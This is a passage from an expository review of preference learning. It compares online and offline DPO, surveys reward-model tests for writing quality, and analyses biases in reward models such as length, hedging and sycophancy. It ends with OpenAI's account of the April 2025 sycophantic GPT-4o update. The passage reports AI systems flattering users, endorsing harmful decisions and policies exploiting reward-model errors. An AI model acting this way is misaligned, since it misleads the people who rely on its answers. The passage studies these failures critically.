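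On HH-RLHF, training on only the annotator's most confident labels gave better results than training on the full set of human labels. But these results came from single runs scored by another reward model, so the gain could partly reflect agreement between the two models. Afzali and colleagues then weighted each pair by $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$, where $\Delta$ is the annotator's score gap. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10. If differences in style tend to produce small gaps, the policy will learn little from them.

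### Why a reward model helps at all

The advantage of online training is puzzling in terms of information theory. All the information about human preferences is in the comparisons. A reward model trained on them can lose some of that information but cannot add any. New samples from the policy cannot add any either, since their labels are only the reward model's predictions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that online and offline training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where policies and reward models can represent exactly the same reward functions and training always finds the exact optimum.

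Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise, using DPO with the same settings online and offline. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt for the reward model to score. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policies' across a range of dataset sizes. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human labels, so the reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

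Swamy and colleagues explain this with the generation–verification gap: for many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly, whereas offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the comparisons. On this explanation, the advantage of on-policy training should vanish with unlimited data.

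Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the implicit reward models inside DPO policies. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the rival explanation that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

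### Closing the gap between judging and writing

The account predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard to learn as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

One experiment simplified the writing task by limiting summaries to two words, with GPT-4o supplying the preferences. Choosing two words takes almost no planning, so it is about as simple as judging them. Online training raised the win rate by only about one percentage point.

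They also made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To score summaries this way, a model must in effect have learned the reference for every prompt, so it could simply generate that reference itself. Online training did not improve on offline DPO. Another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

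Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. With a two-word limit, an offline policy has little room to move probability to unexamined text, so Rafailov and colleagues' account would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate because its input did not include the references. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

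If judging a poem is as hard to learn as writing one, the hypothesis implies that on-policy training should have little advantage over offline training for poetry. This is an inference, since Swamy and colleagues tested only summaries.

Whether the condition holds probably depends on the kind of preference. Ziegler and colleagues' reward models learned broad styles from few comparisons, so judging may well be the easier task for such preferences. To judge whether a metaphor is fresh or a cliché, a model may need much of the knowledge it would need to write a fresh one. As in the ROUGE-L experiment, the right answer for some preferences also depends on information the model does not have. For instance, whether a condolence letter is tactful may depend on a family history that is not in the prompt.

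The size of the on-policy advantage in poetry depends on how many comparisons a model needs to learn to judge poems and how many it needs to learn to write them. People can often recognise a good poem that they could not have written, but this does not establish how many comparisons a model needs for either skill. A smaller on-policy advantage would not make offline training good at poetry, because both methods would be limited by the same comparisons.

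### Fresh samples with fresh judgements

The argument that new samples add no information assumes a fixed judge, so it doesn't apply when people judge each new batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. Each update moves the policy closer to the optimal policy for the true reward. Its next responses are then more like the optimal policy's, so comparisons between these responses give more information about the remaining errors.

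Let $C$ measure how poorly a policy's responses can cover those of the target, $R$ be a limit on the distance between the starting policy and the target, and $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}}\approx\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

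With $C$ at 10,000, $R$ at 9.2 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, offline training needs about a million comparisons and on-policy training about 45,000. Both methods initially need roughly $C$ comparisons because the starting policy rarely produces the relevant responses. After that, poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed for each gain in precision in offline training, but not in on-policy training.

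The offline figure is a worst case, and the theory uses a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. It also assumes that the judge's choices follow people's true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if they don't, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. If the judge is a reward model, efficient on-policy training therefore also helps the policy learn that model's mistakes.

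### Checkable and uncheckable tasks

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online training on mathematics problems and everyday requests, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the offline runs, the model trained on responses it had written before training began. In the semi-online runs, they replaced the response-generating model with the latest policy every few updates, and in the online runs they did so after every update. For everyday requests, the reward model Athene scored the responses in both the offline and online runs.

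| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The Math500 results come from training on mathematics, and the other two columns from training on everyday requests, with GPT-4 models as judges. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and a little under half on the other two benchmarks. The judge was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the samples. This supports Tang and colleagues' conclusion that a policy learns best from responses like its own current ones.

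Those responses need not come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the model that writes them only once every 100 training updates gave 58.9 per cent, as good as fully online training. On everyday requests, an interval of 100 made training unstable, but intervals of five and ten worked well.

The online advantage is no smaller on the uncheckable task, but this is weak evidence against the prediction about taste, because everyday requests are not mainly a matter of taste and the two benchmarks include mathematics and coding questions. The experiment is also a poor test of the generation–verification gap, since Athene labeled the data for both methods and had already had its own preference training.

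Relying on Athene had drawbacks for the online policies. Their responses to everyday requests grew longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's preference for length. To partly compensate, they divided the reward by length when choosing which version of each policy to keep. Online DPO on everyday requests alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent, while training on both tasks together raised it to 57.3. They ran this test only with online DPO, so it does not show whether offline training would have reduced accuracy less.

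### What changes when training goes offline

Switching to offline training does not remove errors in the preference data, because DPO learns from the same choices as a reward model would. Rafailov and colleagues' length results are an example. On-policy training with a fixed reward model cannot correct these errors either, because the reward model was trained on the same data.

Unlike offline training, on-policy training keeps relying on a separate model to score text that the policy has only just learned to write. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the proxy reward model was more accurate than the policies on this text, but its accuracy fell as training went on. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit scoring errors that would have been harmless in a fixed dataset. Offline training avoids these repeated queries, but it has no check on the new responses that become more likely.

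The two methods also differ in how developers correct reward errors. In on-policy training, a developer who finds that the reward model overrates flattery can correct the reward model and train again on the same prompts. With DPO, the implicit reward model is the policy itself, so the developer has to change the comparisons or the loss.

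## Tests of reward models on writing quality and style

Developers usually look for a reward model's errors by running it on responses that people have already judged and counting how often it gives the better one the higher score. RewardBench 2, a widely used test of this kind, has 1,865 items. Most require the reward model to score one good response above three worse ones, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. The items mainly concern facts, mathematics, safety and following instructions, and the responses are short. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, put their average length at 312 tokens, or a few paragraphs. A high score on RewardBench 2 is therefore little evidence that a reward model can judge a poem or a long story.

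### Choosing between competent texts

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test of writing quality. Researchers at ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, an open research community, released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The test has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, including poetry, fiction, product manuals and advertisements.

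Two creative writing teachers outlined the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines, and the teachers checked the results. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic filter discarded about 15 per cent of these for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

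Eleven trained annotators then rated responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant publishable, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic and a 0 unusable. The team accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators ranked the responses the same way, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

The team tested 21 models. Four were sequence-classifier reward models, which output one number per response. Three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing. The other 14 were general language models used as judges. They were instructed to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance but had no special training for the task.

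| Kind of model | Number tested | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-classifier reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
| General models as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

The classifiers scored 52.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts this with scores of about 95 per cent on the original RewardBench, and concludes that current preference learning mainly teaches models to detect objective errors. The two tests also differ in their prompts, response lengths and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing objective errors.

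### How well the findings hold up

The paper's summary gives the accuracy of generative reward models as 81.8 per cent, but this is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3 per cent in Chinese. The six generative results in the table above average 64.6 per cent. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a model of the same series and size that started from a different base model, scored 56.8 per cent in English and 50.3 per cent in Chinese. Its 14-billion-parameter version scored 62.5 per cent in English, about the same as the best classifier.

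Writing out reasons is therefore not enough to make a model judge writing well. Among the general models, those with a reasoning mode did no better on average than those without, and OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1 per cent in English. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that intermediate reasoning may be necessary for judging subjective quality, but its results better support its warning that explicit reasoning is not a complete solution.

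The paper also calls the classifiers' average statistically indistinguishable from chance. That description does not fit every classifier. On 1,200 pairs, the standard error for guessing is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1200}}\approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the 62.6 per cent that the classifier RM-Mistral-7B scored in English is almost nine standard errors above chance. At least one ordinary reward model had learned something about what these annotators like, although it still chose wrongly on more than a third of the pairs.

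One of the classifier results is probably a copying error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average. Two unrelated models would almost never match so closely. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the classifiers' average only to 53.5 per cent, so the main finding would hold unless the true score was much higher. But the paper's claim that larger classifiers do no better relies partly on Skywork-Gemma's English scores. Without them, the remaining evidence is that it scored 51.2 per cent in Chinese and a smaller Skywork model scored 52.0 per cent. According to the text, three of the four classifiers score below 50 per cent in their weaker language, but in the table only the two with matching rows do.

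Some of the largest differences between genres come from very small samples. AceMath scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing, which the paper describes as catastrophic instability. The model probably got 2 of 11 poetry pairs and 8 of 13 role-playing pairs right, since those fractions match the percentages. Random guessing would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3 per cent of the time. The tables contain 42 scores for Chinese poetry and scripts, which seem to have 11 pairs each, so we should expect one or two results this low from luck alone. The English samples for poetry, scripts and role-playing are also small, at about 25, 23 and 29 pairs.

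These sample sizes help when other papers reuse the results. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the English scores beside a score of 44.7 per cent for another model, RRM-7B. RRM-7B's results for the three small genres fit samples of 11, 11 and 13, which are the Chinese sizes, so it was probably tested on different pairs from the other models in the table.

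Large differences remain in the bigger genres. As a judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1 agreed with annotators on 61.7 per cent of the English promotional pairs and 40.8 per cent of the English fiction pairs, with more than 200 pairs in each genre. A developer could not assume that a model that judges promotional texts fairly well can also judge fiction.

Length is a more serious problem. The paper describes the pairs as matched in length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, so a minority of very long responses accounts for much of the gap. The paper does not report the accuracy of always picking the longer response, which would show how much accuracy a model could gain from length alone.

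The judgements cover more than taste. The annotators' guidelines asked whether a response met every constraint in the request and, for non-fiction, whether its facts were accurate. A rating of 1 could mean awkward wording, a rigid template or the wrong language. The rejected English responses averaged 1.6 and the preferred ones 2.9, so in many pairs one response is good enough to publish and the other has visible faults. The reward models' low scores are more worrying because most of the models failed to detect differences in quality that were clear to trained readers.

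### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test judges on long documents such as research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. Its creative writing part is a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. This part therefore tests newer judges on pairs that may have the same flaws, and does not independently confirm the original result. Chen and colleagues tested only general language models as judges, not sequence-classifier reward models.

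The test covered seven models, one of them both with and without a thinking mode. When given no criteria, they agreed with the annotators on 51 to 64 per cent of the writing pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 53 per cent and Kimi-K2.6 scored 56 per cent, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, scored highest at 64 per cent. With only 263 pairs, differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

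Chen and colleagues found that rubrics and reference answers helped judges on tasks with explicit criteria. A rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 55 to 71 per cent, and a reference answer raised accuracy in checking final answers from 55 to 82 per cent. On creative writing, a rubric raised average accuracy only from 57.7 to 57.8 per cent, and the researchers had no suitable reference answers.

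Part of the judges' poor performance came from the order in which they read the two responses. Chen and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times, contradicting itself, on 79 per cent of the writing pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 62 per cent and Kimi-K2.6 on 11 per cent.

A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as 50 per cent. If $q$ is the share of such pairs and $a$ is the accuracy on the others, the overall accuracy is

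$$A=\frac{q}{2}+(1-q)\,a.$$

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an overall accuracy of 58.4 per cent. Assuming that both models always gave a verdict, it was right on about 72 per cent of the pairs where it was consistent, and Kimi-K2.6 was right on only 57 per cent of its consistent pairs. The two have similar overall scores, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to identify good writing in a minority of cases and choose by position in the rest, while Kimi-K2.6 gives stable verdicts that often differ from the annotators'. Discarding inconsistent verdicts would give a developer a more reliable set from DeepSeek-V4-Flash but would not help much with Kimi-K2.6.

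### Votes from readers

*LitBench* (2025) takes its judgements from members' votes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Its test uses stories from 2023 onwards, because older ones are more likely to be in the training data of the models it tests. Older stories form a separate training set for reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026) counts 2,480 comparisons in the released test, some of them repeated.

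These stories avoid one weakness of WritingPreferenceBench, in which language models wrote every response. But *Beyond Correctness* objects that the votes mix quality with popularity and timing, for instance because a story posted early may get more readers. Vote totals can also poorly reflect an individual reader's taste. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on language models, in which the correlation between a person's own ranking of the models and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another.

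Still, models can learn to predict Reddit votes, and Raychev and colleagues' gold model did so for 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had no comparable training for it, and one of them was built for mathematics. Their low scores may partly reflect a lack of suitable training data. The comparison is loose, because votes and trained annotators' judgements measure different things, and the 79 per cent may include easy pairs, such as a polished story and a careless one.

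Two other tests point to similar difficulties. *StoryAlign* (2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test of story preferences, and reports that existing reward models struggle with it. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) criticises tests that only compare two responses, and has reward models rank several responses by how well they meet specific requirements. A reward model might reliably separate the best response from the worst but confuse the ones in between, which are mostly what a policy that already writes fairly well would produce.

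### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model's accuracy shows how often it errs, but gives little indication of why. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes by changing one feature of a response while keeping its answer the same. They tested five sequence-classifier reward models. Four are recent models with high scores on RewardBench 2, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model.

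A test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each problem, both about 180 words long, and then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the long one.

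| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer long | Correct answer long, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it appeared accurate only when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They often score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, after their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Few readers would choose a wrong solution because it is shorter, though some may prefer the concise version of a correct one. Part of the drop may have a less serious cause, which is that the rewriting introduced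 mistakes.

Fein and colleagues' second test, on hedging, compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. When they hedged the correct answer and stated the incorrect one directly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a fall of 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 for the others. When both versions are wrong, a good reward model should favour the one that admits doubt. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in at most 10 per cent of cases on each of the four question sets, and in less than 1 per cent on mathematics.

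Hedging affects meaning as well as tone, because readers use it to judge how far to trust an answer. A policy trained on these scores could raise its reward by sounding certain, whether or not it was right. Ordinary comparisons could easily fail to correct this error if the correct answers in the data mostly sound confident.

Fein and colleagues then tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used only questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest, and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer on 24 to 63 per cent of these questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so on 58 per cent, almost as often as the much older DeBERTa model. Researchers call this sycophancy, though the term also covers flattery and other ways of pleasing a user, which this experiment did not test.

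When a question listed possible answers, their order also affected accuracy. DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct answer was last, while the newer models generally did better if it was first.

### Sensitivity to familiar styles

The tests so far used questions with known answers. To study style in open-ended text, Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They used 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' requests.

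Their measure starts with how probable language model $m$ finds a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They take the log-probability, divide it by the number of bytes in the response to allow for length, and call the result $s_m$. Common phrases are probable under every model, so they subtract the median value for the nine other models in their panel:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{k\neq m}\, s_k(y\mid x).$$

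A high value means the response looks more like model $m$'s writing than the other models' writing. They then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the reward.

Most correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The largest corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign that reward models favour familiar style. This is plausible, because the output of a few model families makes up much of the public preference data. However, the measure does not hold quality constant. If text that resembles Qwen's is also better on average, an unbiased reward model would show the same correlation. To separate style from quality, researchers would need versions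 of the same response that differ in style but that readers consider equally good.

The earlier *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models of the time all tended to favour responses with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding biased data that made up less than 1 per cent of the total was enough to give a reward model a strong formatting bias. Best-of-n sampling and online DPO could then exploit that bias, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

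Human evaluators shared this preference, which is a problem for any test based on human choices. If labelers pick bulleted answers because they look organised, a reward model that favours bullets will score well. Trained annotators may judge differently. The WritingPreferenceBench guidelines cite starting every paragraph with a subheading as an example of a formulaic response. A developer has to decide which group's judgement counts as the true reward before a test can show whether a formatting preference is an error.

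### Removing a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers. If a bias corresponds to one direction in the space of these vectors, removing that direction from $h$ should remove the bias.

To find the direction for length, they computed the average vector for long correct answers and subtracted the average vector for concise ones. Scaling the result to length one gives a vector $p$, called a probe. The repair then subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along the probe:

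$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the repair removes that part completely, and with a smaller value it removes only a share of it.

For many reward models, the last step is a weighted sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it as $r=w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed after training. Substituting $h'$ for $h$ gives the repaired score:

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

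The method can correct a bias towards long answers or against them. Suppose $w\cdot p$ is 0.5, and $p\cdot h$ is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a concise one. The length direction then adds 1.5 points to the long answer and 0.5 to the concise one, and a full repair removes this one-point advantage. If $w\cdot p$ is −0.5, the long answer has a one-point disadvantage, which the same repair removes.

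The repair brought accuracy on long correct answers much closer to accuracy on concise ones (last column of the table above). For DeBERTa, this meant a fall from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, because it could not identify correct answers without the length signal. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The repair also nearly eliminated the average loss of 22.6 points from hedging, leaving effects that ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

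The repair was less complete for position bias. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but hardly changed for Skywork-Llama-8B, going from 7.6 to 7.7.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with whether it had identified the correct answer. Removing the full direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of the direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer would therefore have to choose how much of the direction to remove for each reward model.

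The same method failed for sycophancy. After the repair, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured users' wrong suggestions on 16 per cent of one set of questions, down from 37 per cent. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 57 to 17 per cent. On mathematics, the repair raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of favouring wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 per cent. The probe captures agreement with the user, and these models represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong. To penalise only agreement with wrong suggestions, a reward model has to take account of the correct answer.

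Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to model style as a bias too complex for a linear repair, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained linear classifiers to detect each bias from the vector $h$ and measured the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The values were 0.66 to 0.85 for style and 0.84 to 1.00 for length. But position, which they classify as simple, had values of only about 0.65 for two of the five reward models. They may still be right that style is harder to isolate, because tone, word choice and structure vary with content and can affect quality.

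Nadaf's results are a reason to test such repairs directly instead of inferring their effects from a reward model's structure. He calculated how much each component of two reward models added to the score, then altered the components' outputs and measured how the score changed. The two measures were almost unrelated in one model, with an average rank correlation of −0.03, and negatively correlated in the other, at −0.26. The repair by Fein and colleagues acts just before the final score, so its immediate effect is easier to calculate, but only an experiment can show whether it improves the scores.

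### Test accuracy and behaviour in training

The repairs barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the standard test. It was 70.1 per cent before the repair, 69.3 per cent after removing the length direction and 70.1 per cent after removing the hedging direction. Fein and colleagues present this as evidence that the repairs do little harm. It also means that a developer who looked only at RewardBench 2 could not have detected a hedging bias that lowers scores by 23 points in a controlled test. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, scores 89 per cent on RewardBench 2 but drops 27 points when the correct answer is hedged.

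A test can also miss a bias by pooling responses to different prompts, since only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect training and best-of-n sampling. Fein and colleagues compared their probe-based repair with an earlier length correction by Huang and colleagues, using 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. When they pooled all the prompts, the earlier correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, it raised the average slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher. The probe method reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04, although for this test they built new probes from similar open-ended prompts instead of reusing the mathematics probes.

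The researchers then used the repaired reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, and almost all the gain came from DeBERTa. For the newer models, the repair changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So a bias that is large in constructed pairs may matter little when a policy's natural responses rarely differ in that feature. Training might make such differences more common, since it can make a policy's text longer or more confident. The researchers did not train a policy on the repaired scores, so they did not test this.

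Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show whether a reward model's errors have a common cause. Suppose two reward models each agree with readers on half of a set of story pairs, so both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. The first gives nearly random scores with tiny gaps, and training on it would change the policy's style slowly and without a clear direction. The second gives a large bonus to every story with a hopeful ending, which readers like half the time. Training on it would soon fill the policy's stories with hopeful endings.

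A better-designed test might predict training results more reliably than the fixed tests used by Razin and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures six dimensions of preference separately and reports a strong correlation between its scores and alignment results. A developer would still need evidence that the correlation holds for literary style.

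A test the size of WritingPreferenceBench can easily miss rare flaws. Its English part contains 2,400 responses, if none appears twice. If a kind of overscored response never occurred among them, it could still make up as much as one in 800 of the responses from the same source, at the 95 per cent confidence level. By the formula for the optimal policy, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward 0.67 points higher than that of the other responses would be enough to make that kind as common as all the others combined.

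## Incident reports from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases where errors in its reward signals changed how ChatGPT talked to the public. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. From November 2025, a series of newer models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. Unlike the experiments described so far, both accounts concern commercial models in everyday use. But they come from the company that built the models, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check them.

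### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them in a single candidate. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The proxy reward is therefore a weighted mixture of these signals, and poorly chosen weights can make it worse even if no single signal gets worse.

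The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. The update's other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. The company believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

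Suppose the original mixture scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.15. The flattering answer still scores 0.05 lower with either change alone, but 0.1 higher with both. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 12 per cent of the time before the changes, 38 per cent with either one and 73 per cent with both. I invented these numbers because OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, but the example shows why testing each change separately is not enough.

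Thumbs data also have a weakness that ordinary labels can avoid. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own plans or opinions, so developers cannot assign prompts to raters at random. Users also rate the advice before they know how it turned out. Someone with a bad business plan may reward praise for it and regret that a year later. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But Fein and colleagues found that reward models without thumbs data also favour users' wrong suggestions, so thumbs data are not the only possible source of the problem.

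### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's report.

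*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B tests preferred this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI reported that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the interviews suggest that some employees had identified the problem more clearly than OpenAI's report implies.

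OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the March version already had the problem, the reward signal that OpenAI added in April cannot fully explain it.

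The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Restoring the old version removed the new reward signal, the other training changes and any faulty instructions together, so it could not show how much each contributed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would revise how it collects feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law objected in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its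 fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

Some users preferred a more agreeable chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the older model's manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10 per cent of the user discussions it examined. Some of this may reflect a legitimate preference for warmth, and a single default personality cannot suit both these users and those who want a less agreeable chatbot. But endorsing someone's decision to stop taking medication, which Georgetown Law lists among the reported replies, is not helpful even if the user prefers a warm tone.

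### Creature metaphors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said users would be able to choose from several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

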